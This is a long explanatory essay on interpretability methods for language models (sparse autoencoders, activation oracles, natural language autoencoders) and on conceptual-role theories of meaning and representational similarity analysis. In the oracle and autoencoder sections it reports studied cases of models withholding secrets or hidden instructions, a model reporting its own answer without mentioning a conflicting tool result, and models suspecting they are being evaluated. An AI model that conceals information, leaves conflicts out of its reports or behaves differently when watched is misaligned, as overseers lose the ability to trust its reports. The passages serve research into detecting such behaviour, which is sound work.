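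Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared mattered less. They fired less than half as often as the stable features, and their labels were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Deleting them also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable features.

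Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. If a network represents something as a plane, two SAEs can describe that plane equally well with different pairs of axes, so the individual features would be arbitrary even though the region is not. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole space, so finding it again is much weaker evidence than finding a particular direction again. The researchers also pooled the stable features of several runs into a new SAE that reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

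SAEs of different sizes also learn different features. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a general feature in a smaller one. Feature absorption is a more awkward problem. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with "L", which may fail to fire on "lion" because a separate feature for that word fires instead.

A TopK SAE on the toy network shows why this happens. Suppose it has six features and can use only one at a time: the plural and singular directions, plus one direction each for "queen", "queens", "king" and "kings". On "tables", the plural feature has the highest value, so it fires. On "queens" it has the same value, 1.41, but the "queens" feature has a value of 2.45 and fires instead. The SAE reconstructs all six states perfectly with one feature each, whereas the earlier version needed two for every person, but its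 plural feature now fires only on "tables".

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes tests for this in real models, using the first letters of words because the right answers are easy to check. A linear probe finds the direction that carries the first letter, and a second probe picks the SAE features that best predict it. *Tree SAE* (2026) explains that absorption is measured from cases where those features fail to detect the letter. Splitting is recorded when adding a feature raises the F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, by more than 0.03. None of the SAEs tested in *A is for Absorption* matched the linear probe, and changing their settings reduced absorption without eliminating it. In the paper's case study, the specific feature also carried the first-letter information that affected the model's output, so editing only the general feature would have missed it.

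Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only if a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study both cells and organs without asking which is the real level, and a researcher may want coarse features for one purpose and fine ones for another. This is a good answer to splitting but not to absorption, because a feature that fires on every word starting with "L" except "lion" doesn't represent starting with "L" at any level of detail.

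Another complaint is that simpler methods often do the same jobs better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting concepts and steering models. Korznikov and colleagues cite it among several results in which SAEs did worse on practical tasks. These results matter most when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, because a labelled dataset then gives a probe an advantage that an SAE doesn't have.

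Researchers still use SAEs in 2026, mostly as a source of hypotheses. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs in general, and propose requiring any new design to beat their random baselines.

### Models that describe activations in words

A list of active features has no grammar. As Chalmers observed, it doesn't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", but a sentence can. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the experimenters add an activation v to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

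h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the state it is added to. The oracle trained on roughly one million examples. In some, it answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it had to produce up to 20 of the tokens that came just before or after the activations.

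Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that withheld information. In one test, a model gave hints about a word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a test involving hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. In a third test, where the withheld information was the user's gender, the oracle also beat the best earlier internal method, which used SAEs.

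An oracle can answer correctly without reading the answer from the activation. It may recover the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader could. This is called text inversion, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to it. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can make good guesses. Answers that neither text inversion nor guessing explained were often too vague to be wrong, or confidently false when the question required detail.

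The cleanest check uses facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. They then fed activations from a prompt that gave only a name to an oracle trained on the original model. The oracle had never learned the facts, and recovering the prompt would yield only the name. The open models' oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Some of the information must have come from the activations, but most answers were wrong.

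In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part, and had another model write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the first part's words alone. They also supplied activations from five layers instead of one and made the added vectors stronger. Their chance-adjusted benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and a separate score for avoiding made-up details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

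An oracle's results also depend on how it is scored. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". But its probability of "yes" tended to be higher when "yes" was correct, which gave an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also compared an oracle with a model that read only the text, asking each why a model was about to change course. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation and 2.10 from the last 50, which was better than the model that read the text. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps to detect guesses. On the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases.

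### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Training an oracle requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using a pair of models. A verbaliser turns the activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to maximise

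reward = −|h − reconstruction from the text|²

while the reconstructor learns to predict h from the same text. Like an SAE, the pair learns to compress and rebuild activations, but the list of feature values has become a few paragraphs of English. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true. The two models could develop a private code in which ordinary phrases stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' usual meanings.

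Another reason for caution is that the verbaliser first learned to produce another model's summaries of the text. Before the reinforcement learning, both models trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the passages. The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The proportion of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

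Claims about what the model is computing are harder to check than claims about the text, and need other evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum was 491, then received 492 from a faulty tool. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool. SAE features for "ends with 91" supported this, since they had been active from the original question onward.

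Editing the descriptions provides a causal test. After the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The experimenters changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that suited a mouse. The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so in another experiment the edit did not name the output. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, although the user asked for an odd one. Odd answers were more common after changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description than after adding a random vector. These results are good evidence that the reconstructor can turn words into directions the model responds to, but weaker evidence that the verbaliser had described the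 original state correctly, because editing a false description might have steered the model just as well.

It is even harder to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since the model may never mention it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed such suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The verbaliser might have been responding only to the format of the benchmark's text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being evaluated, and the descriptions changed as predicted. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic also had the expected effect, but unlike steering, it changed the prompt as well as the activations.

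## What conceptual-role theories say about internal states

A label such as "plural nouns" describes what a feature responds to. Conceptual-role theorists hold that a state can respond to something perfectly without being a concept of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates this with a thermostat, which responds reliably to its surroundings but understands nothing. Someone with the concept *red* must also know that a red thing is coloured and isn't blue. On this view, a state is the concept *red* because of such connections.

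Reference alone also doesn't explain how someone can believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. The two terms refer to the same substance, but this person draws different conclusions from them.

### From use to inference

Conceptual-role theories grew out of Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. This is too loose, because things without meaning, such as hammers and the word "abracadabra", also have uses. In the 1950s the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars narrowed use to inference. On his account, understanding "brother" means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

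Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, applies the idea to representations inside the head. An expression's conceptual role is the part it plays in causing reasoning and decisions, and in linking what the senses take in to what the body does. Block imagines a mind that contains the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence has effects like these:

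- When the mind also contains "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to add "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL".
- When it contains "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to add "FELIX IS NOT A CAT".
- When the question "IS FELIX AN ANIMAL?" comes up, it tends to search for "FELIX IS A CAT".

A state's conceptual role doesn't include all of its effects. Block compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever affects human dining but not how herring may amuse penguins. Two people can mean the same thing even if one takes longer to reach the same conclusion. Some effects also count even though they never happen. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) includes the effects a thought would have had if other states had been different. An experimenter can find these effects in a neural network by changing the other states.

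It is harder to say which inferences matter. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another doesn't, it is unclear whether they have the same concept. Block thinks the role can't be restricted to inferences that are true by definition, because "cat" and "dog" would then have the same meaning. He suggests treating sameness of meaning as a matter of degree, which is also the usual reply to the objection that no two people would ever share a concept.

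Hartry Field had offered a more exact definition in 1977. Two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C

where P is the person's degree of belief. If seeing white grains vanish in water would make you confident that table salt dissolves but leave you unsure about sodium chloride, the two sentences have different roles for you. Block objects that the definition leaves out an important kind of reasoning, in which people invent new hypotheses. It is tempting to apply the formula to language models, since they output conditional probabilities, but those are probabilities that a text will continue in a certain way. A model can expect a fairy tale to mention dragons without believing in them.

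### How far a role extends

Gilbert Harman, who did much to revive the theory, thought that conceptual roles include relations to the world. In a 1982 passage that Block quotes, Harman holds that part of what makes something the concept *red* is its involvement in perceiving red objects, and that the concept of danger depends partly on how it affects action. Sellars had called these connections language-entry and language-departure moves. A later paper by Harman, excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, adds relations to things in the past and future. Inference matters even for colour concepts. For example, green is a sign that some fruits are unripe, and something red at a certain place and time isn't also green there.

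Block calls Harman's roles "long-armed" and prefers short-armed ones, which stop at the skin. He draws on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If a man on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth both find their trousers on fire, each will think "water puts out fires" and jump into the nearest pool. Their thoughts have the same short-armed role, which explains why they act the same way. But they are thinking about different liquids, so Block adds reference as a second factor. He doubts that Harman can avoid doing the same. If the role of "Aristotle" has to extend back through a chain of speakers to Aristotle himself, the part of the role outside the head looks much like a theory of reference.

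For a language model trained on text, the boundary equivalent to the skin is the token stream, so a short-armed role runs from input tokens to output tokens. Some theorists define the role more narrowly, including only the inferences from one sentence or thought to another. If only internal relations counted, +1 and −1 would be interchangeable in the toy network.

### What a system infers and what it ought to infer

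Naturalists about conceptual roles, including Block and Harman, define them by what a thinker does or would infer, while normativists such as Robert Brandom define them by what a thinker may or ought to infer. These definitions give different roles when people reason badly. For example, many people expect black after a run of reds at roulette. Block asks whether a concept's role has to include fallacies of this kind, but declines to answer.

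Idealising also has a drawback, because real people may not reason in the idealised way. Nobody, for example, updates their beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. Harman calculated that doing so would require about a billion conditional probabilities for thirty pieces of evidence, because thirty claims can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations.

Experiments on a network's activations reveal which inferences it actually makes, so they bear most directly on the naturalist versions. Brandom locates the norms of inference in a community's practices. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) think this makes his theory a good fit for language models, because it doesn't require us to settle whether they have private intentions. They find the normative element partly in training on human ratings, which rewards the answers people prefer. But a system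 can conform to a norm without being answerable to it, and ratings of whole answers reveal little about what any particular internal state means.

### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses conceptual-role theory to argue that these models have some grasp of meaning. It starts from the premise that many terms are meaningful but refer to nothing. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists, and "perpetual motion machine", although none could exist. We can also work out that the king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, although the city has no king. Even where there is an object, it may not be what matters, as when a treaty remains valid after someone destroys the paper it was written on.

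Their next premise is that such terms get their meaning from relations among concepts. They use postage stamps as an example. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something the sender pays for and attaches to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. The concept therefore depends on *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*, and changes when they do. For example, when credit cards were introduced, people immediately knew they could use them to buy stamps.

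Piantadosi and Hill conclude that to find out what a model means, we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. We can't determine this from its architecture, training data or training objective, because these may not reveal how the states are related.

The stamp example is good evidence that appearance doesn't define the concept, but weaker evidence against reference. Piantadosi and Hill argue that reference can't determine the concept because nobody could have considered every possible stamp in advance. But a word can refer to things its users have never considered, as "prime number" refers to infinitely many numbers. Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. They also think that the right relations allow a thinker to work out what a word refers to.

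If roles constitute meaning, then facts about a model's architecture, data and objective can't constitute it, but they can still be evidence of what the model's states mean. For example, the toy network can only output "is" or "are", so we know from its design that no state in it plays the role of *postage stamp*. Piantadosi and Hill have a stronger argument against critics who infer that a model has no concepts merely because it was trained to predict words.

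Whether predicting text gives a model the right relations is still an empirical question. Some researchers expect that it can, because human concepts produced the text, and people worked out a theory of gravity from the movements it produced in the moon. They also cite a 1980 result by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single series of measurements. This is only an analogy, because nobody knows whether text preserves enough about thought for a similar reconstruction, but it makes it harder to be confident in advance about what a system can't learn from text.

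### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people and learns to predict them well enough to impersonate one of them. The octopus has never seen anything the messages are about, so if it were asked to find a coconut, it wouldn't know which object to pick. What it knows about other words wouldn't help, because it has never seen their referents either.

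Piantadosi and Hill reply that this assumes, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People used the word "water" meaningfully long before they knew that water was H₂O. In the same way, the octopus doesn't know some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but it knows others.

This is a good answer to the claim that the octopus grasps no meaning at all, but the comparison with water overstates what the octopus can do. People who knew no chemistry could still find water, whereas the octopus can't find a coconut. On Harman's version of the theory, perception is part of a concept's role, so the octopus lacks a central part of the concept. On Block's version, it may have much of the inner factor, but that doesn't explain how its word refers to coconuts. The octopus does better with "treaty" or "justice", which depend less on perception. The argument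 is about systems that learn only from text, so it doesn't apply in the same form to models that also take in images.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on explaining meaning in terms of reference and speakers' intentions. They still doubt that conceptual-role theory applies to language models. They think the models' processing doesn't resemble the inference the theory describes and lacks the non-linguistic representations that such inference draws on.

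The test seems to be whether the right states lead to the right states, not resemblance, because Block's roles deliberately leave out most of how a system gets from one thought to the next. The worry about non-linguistic representations is stronger, but Freire and colleagues also accept that models can develop states that systematically track the world. They add that, as with h2, a model may not use the information researchers can decode from it.

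### Following the rules for "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a string of words has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs about it, and that language models have none of the right kind. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she has said something about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment depends on which she had in mind, even if everyone else can see that the object is a cricket bat.

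A conceptual-role theorist might answer that some words need no such help. According to Piantadosi and Hill, the symbol AND means conjunction if it interacts in the right way with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE. Harman uses the two rules that students learn in an introductory logic course:

from A and B, infer "A and B"

from "A and B", infer A, and infer B

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that rules like these fix the meaning of "and" and that language models follow them, but they still deny that a model's "and" means anything. An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its 1s may stand for a high voltage or a light being on. The rules describe conjunction only if A and B stand for propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that a model's outputs don't express propositions.

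The AND-gate shows that two rules in isolation can't establish what a symbol means, but conceptual-role theorists never meant to test "and" in isolation. In Block's example, "FELIX IS A CAT" has a role of its own that connects it to animals, and a defender of the theory would expect A and B to get their content the same way. The objection therefore works only if nothing else in the model has content either, which is what the two sides disagree about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that we can reinterpret the larger structure as easily as the small one, because they think any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations. Experiments can address whether a richer structure rules out more of these interpretations.

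Their case against intentions in language models relies partly on the claim that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means. This is true of a token's starting vector, but later states depend on context, as Arai and Tsugawa stress. The state at "bat" after a paragraph about caves will differ from the state after a paragraph about cricket. This removes one reason to think the model can't distinguish the two meanings, though it doesn't prove that either state is about bats.

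Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require intentions to be conscious or explicit. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, as when Sita's thought about the animal explains her words. Part of their case is therefore testable. If changing a model's state from one sense of "bat" to the other changed what it wrote next, the model would have at least the causal part of such an intention, though they would still want evidence that the state represents the animal.

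They also imagine English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its text had the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights. They take this to show that a model isn't sensitive to meaning. Block would see it as another Twin Earth case, in which two systems have the same inner roles but refer to different things.

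### Evidence from answers and evidence from states

Piantadosi and Hill want researchers to look for meaning in the relations among internal states, and they hold their opponents to that standard. Their own evidence only partly meets it, because much of it concerns models' outputs. They mention models that extend stories, answer factual questions and solve quantitative problems, and argue that all of this requires sensitivity to conceptual roles.

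On a theory based on dispositions, a model's answers count as evidence of conceptual role, because a model that reliably answers that stamps cost money is disposed to make that inference. But the answers don't show which internal state is responsible, or whether the same state supports the model's other inferences about stamps. The model could have learned each answer separately from a different set of phrases.

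Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence does concern internal states. They cite a model trained only on text that recovered key parts of the geometry of colours, and brain-imaging studies in which the language models trained on the most data best accounted for human brain activity. This evidence is closer to what the theory requires, but a match between a model's internal states and colour geometry or brain activity doesn't show that the model uses the matching pattern. Piantadosi and Hill describe no experiment in which someone changes an internal state and then checks which of the model's conclusions change with it.

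### Three claims to test

Piantadosi and Hill say that meaning lies in how states "relate to each other", which could mean that the states resemble one another to different degrees, that each has a unique place in the whole pattern, or that one leads to another. These are separate empirical claims, and one could be true of a network without the others.

**Similarity.** The similarities among a model's states match those among concepts. If people judge *letter* to be more like *parcel* than like *volcano*, the model's state for *letter* should be closer to its state for *parcel* than to its state for *volcano*. The claim would be doubtful if, across many concepts and reasonable measures of distance, the states matched human judgements no better than an untrained copy's states did. If simple counts of which words occur together matched the judgements just as well, the result would be no evidence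 that the model captures anything beyond those counts. A poor match in one layer would be only weak evidence against the claim, since the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer.

Even an excellent match would not test inference. *Hot* and *cold* are similar by most standards, since both are about temperature, but we draw opposite conclusions from "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold".

The identification claim is that a concept's position in the pattern of relations is enough to pick it out. If so, we could remove every label from a model's states, keep only the relations among them, and still tell which state was *postage stamp*. Piantadosi and Hill cite a promising result from 2017, in which Lample and colleagues aligned the word vectors of different languages without being told which words had the same meaning. They also cite Patel and Pavlick, whose models could match their structure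 to the real world after a few examples that linked words to things. Those examples add information from outside the pattern, so this result supports a weaker claim.

The clearest evidence against identification would be two different concepts that could be swapped without changing any relation, as "and" and "or" can in some logical systems. A matching method that did no better than chance would be weaker evidence, because a better method might succeed. If identification did fail, that would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks meaning consists only of relations among internal states. Harman could accept the failure because his conceptual roles include perception and action. Block could accept it too, because his roles include inputs and outputs and he treats reference as a separate factor.

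If a state plays a role in inference, changing it changes the conclusions that depend on it. This kind of role comes closest to what Harman and Block mean. It doesn't require similar concepts to have similar states, because a network could store every concept as a random vector and still draw all the right conclusions.

To test this, one could give a model a story in which Ana sticks a stamp on a letter and posts it, then replace the state for the stamp with the state for a decorative sticker from a matching story. The model should stop inferring that Ana has paid for the postage and assign a lower probability to the letter arriving, but it should still infer that something is stuck to the envelope. If it called the object a sticker but still treated the postage as paid, the state would control the word without having the role of the concept, at least in that context. Other states might hold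 the rest of the role, so the experimenter would have to look for them before concluding that the model lacks the concept. The test would not be fair if the swap also changed unrelated details, such as Ana's name or the weather in the story.

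## Comparing the pattern of similarities among states

Testing whether the similarities among a model's states match those among concepts requires comparing distances in one system with distances in another. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that such comparisons could never establish that states in two systems have similar meanings. They were criticising Paul Churchland's view that concepts are points in the activation space of a brain or network, and that points close together are close in meaning.

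*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) summarises the objection. If a point's meaning depends on its relations to all the other points, what you mean by "dog" depends on what you mean by "lightbulb", and on everything else you think. Philosophers call this view semantic holism. No two people share all their thoughts, so no two people would mean the same thing by any word. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

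Block would reply that sameness of meaning is a matter of degree. But Fodor and Lepore argued that similarity requires a common space. We can measure the distance between two points on one map, but not between points on different maps unless we know that their axes stand for the same things. We would already need to know when two systems mean the same thing in order to know that.

### Comparing networks with different inputs

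Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations fix meaning but deny that the axes have to match. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own space. One can check this by listing the distances between all pairs of points in each network and correlating the two lists. Rotating, shifting or reflecting a space doesn't change its distances, and differences of scale don't affect the correlation. The method also works for networks with different numbers of units.

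They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways to imitate species with different senses. The codes were 12 decimal numbers, 96 binary digits, a smooth bump of activity for each reading, and the three digits of the sample's position in the list. The last code carried some information about colour because the list was sorted by colour. For each code they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights.

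When two networks used the same input code, the correlation between their hidden-layer distances was above 0.87. When they used different codes, it was above 0.8 among the first three codes and somewhat lower for comparisons with the list-position code. A second experiment used networks with 1 to 10 hidden units. Those with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the others, networks with the same code but different sizes had an average correlation of 0.93. Their hidden-layer distances correlated much less with the distances between inputs, at 0.23 for decimals and 0.33 for list positions, so the networks had not just copied the input distances.

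The "species" were less different than they sound, though. Distances between the decimal inputs already correlated at nearly 1 with distances between the bump inputs, and at about 0.6 with distances between the binary ones. List position was the only really different code, and in the second experiment networks that used it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used decimals, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Some agreement was also to be expected because all the networks had learned the same five labels. Any network that groups the reds together and keeps them away from the blues will have shorter distances within colours than between them.

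Churchland thought the method settled the matter. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts Fodor and Lepore's reply that he had missed the point. They had never doubted that distances could be compared across spaces, only that the comparison would measure similarity of meaning. Suppose one person's space places a dog low on size and medium on speed, while another's places it low on usefulness and medium on furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently.

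I think Fodor and Lepore are right about this, but the two spaces in their example would match as a whole only by an unlikely coincidence, with every animal's size corresponding to its usefulness and its speed to its furriness. Laakso and Cottrell answer the objection that similarity can't be measured between spaces with different axes. But a high correlation is evidence of shared meaning only if we can rule out such coincidences. Their method also uses the shared colour samples to pair the points, so it doesn't show that relations among hidden states could identify a concept without labels.

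### Representational similarity analysis

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described the kind of match that Laakso and Cottrell later measured. They pointed out that a mental representation of a square should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but doesn't have to be square itself. They called this a second-order isomorphism because the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects.

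Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this idea into a score. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in 2008. The experimenter presents the same items to two systems, makes a table for each system of the distances between all pairs of items, and correlates the two tables. One of the tables can also come from human similarity judgements.

For a small example, take four nouns from the toy network, and a second network that is identical except that it records gender as ±0.5 instead of ±2. Four items make six pairs:

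| Pair | Distance, first network | Rank | Distance, second network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen, queens | 2.83 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| king, kings | 2.83 | 1.5 | 2.83 | 3.5 |
| queen, king | 4.00 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| queens, kings | 4.00 | 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| queen, kings | 4.90 | 5.5 | 3.00 | 5.5 |
| queens, king | 4.90 | 5.5 | 3.00 | 5.5 |

Tied distances share the average of their ranks. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks. The average rank is 3.5, so the first column's ranks differ from it by −2, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the second column's by 0, 0, −2, −2, 2 and 2. The squares add up to 16 in each column, so

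ρ = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 16 = 0.5

The two networks choose the same verb for every noun, in the same way. They score only 0.5 because one encodes gender more strongly than the other, although neither uses gender to choose the verb. A third network could have the same states as the first but choose its verb from h3. It would score 1 against the first network, yet choose a different verb than the first network does for "queen" and for "kings". RSA scores therefore depend on how strongly a system encodes each property, whether or not it uses that property.

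Four items are also far too few to rule out chance. To see how easily a score could arise by chance, researchers shuffle the pairing, so that "queen" in one network might go with "kings" in the other, and recompute ρ. There are 24 ways to pair four nouns with four nouns. Here 12 of them give a ρ of at least 0.5, and four give 1, so even a perfect score would arise by chance one time in six.

### Water words and temperatures

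In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used RSA to compare two sets of concepts inside the same model. They wanted to know whether a language model arranges its states for "icy water" and "boiling water" in the same way as its states for 1 °C and 100 °C. Their main model was gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google.

Each concept's vector was the model's average activation over texts that express the concept, minus its average over texts that don't. For snow, the first set described everyday scenes with snow, and the second described scenes with no water at all. The texts about water never gave a temperature in numbers, and the texts about temperatures never mentioned water.

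The 18 water words formed three series, each running from cold to hot. One went from ice through slush and puddle to steam, another from hail and snow through rain to steam, and the third from icy water to boiling water. Cowley and colleagues gave each word a rough temperature, such as 8 °C for cold water and 55 °C for hot water, and matched the word with the model's vector for that number.

Cowley and colleagues then compared changes between concepts, which they call moves. The move from icy to boiling water is the vector for boiling water minus the vector for icy water, and its counterpart is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Subtracting removes whatever the two concepts have in common, such as being about water. The three series contain 51 pairs of words, but in two of these pairs both words have the same temperature, which leaves 49 moves. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine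 similarity) between every two moves within the water words, did the same for the temperatures, and correlated the two sets of distances.

At layer 10, ρ was 0.62 for both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Shuffling which word went with which temperature gave an average ρ of 0.31 for Celsius and 0.30 for Fahrenheit. Only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41 for Celsius and 0.43 for Fahrenheit, and shuffled scores were as high as the real ones at most about once in 5,000 shuffles for Celsius and once in 1,000 for Fahrenheit.

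The average is above zero because many moves share a word. Suppose the vectors for three concepts x, y and z all have length 1 and are at right angles. The moves from x to y and from x to z both subtract x, so their cosine similarity is

(y − x) · (z − x) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

Two moves with no concept in common would have a similarity of 0. Shuffling changes which temperature goes with each word, but two moves that share a word still share a temperature in the other table. The same entries therefore tend to be small in both tables, even if the pairing is meaningless, so we should compare 0.62 with 0.31, not 0.

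The two domains hardly share any directions. On average, a water move had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with its Celsius counterpart and 0.08 with its Fahrenheit counterpart. Even among the water moves, which all go from colder to warmer, the average was just 0.16, so no single "warmer" direction accounts for the match. A sparse autoencoder wouldn't have revealed the match either, since none of the 20 features most specific to boiling water was among the 20 most specific to 100 °C.

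This is good evidence that the two sets of states are arranged similarly, but weaker evidence that the arrangement reflects knowledge about temperature. The texts about temperature were templates that differed only in the number, so the vectors may mostly reflect how the model arranges numbers. Testing Fahrenheit as well doesn't rule this out, because converting the temperatures keeps their order and relative spacing. A useful control would match the water words with the same numbers used as prices.

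The match also appeared at the earliest layer tested, where ρ was 0.56 for Celsius against a chance average of 0.34. It may therefore come largely from which words tend to occur together, as with the rough map of geography that Li and colleagues mention. A comparison with vectors built from word counts alone would show how much the model adds.

Cowley and colleagues checked their vectors by steering the model with them and rating how clearly the concept appeared in its output. On a scale from 0 to 2, average ratings ranged across layers from 1.09 to 1.70 for the water words, but only from 0.19 to 0.50 for the Celsius temperatures. Many of the temperature vectors may therefore represent their temperatures poorly, though removing the words and temperatures that steered worst didn't change the result.

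### Metaphors and professions

Cowley and colleagues applied the same method to three familiar metaphors. In "argument is war", for example, "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". The texts used every word literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault. The researchers also repeated the experiments on two models with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the number of layers at which the match was better than at least 95% of shuffles.

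| Domains compared | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water words and °C | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Importance and size | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Argument and war | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ideas and food | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The result for ideas and food is fragile. At layer 10 of Gemma, it was no longer significant after removing one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed the steering check. The metaphors also differ less from ordinary shared directions than the water words do. The average similarity between corresponding moves was only 0.07 to 0.25, but for all three metaphors it was higher than in 95% of shuffles at every layer tested. The model therefore seems to encode part of each metaphor in directions that the two domains share.

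A raw similarity score means little without its baseline. Cowley and colleagues compared five professions, each with the same six roles, so that a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. At layer 10 of Gemma, medicine and law had a ρ of 0.84, much higher than the score for water and temperature, but about 15% of shuffles scored at least as high. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions beat their baselines.

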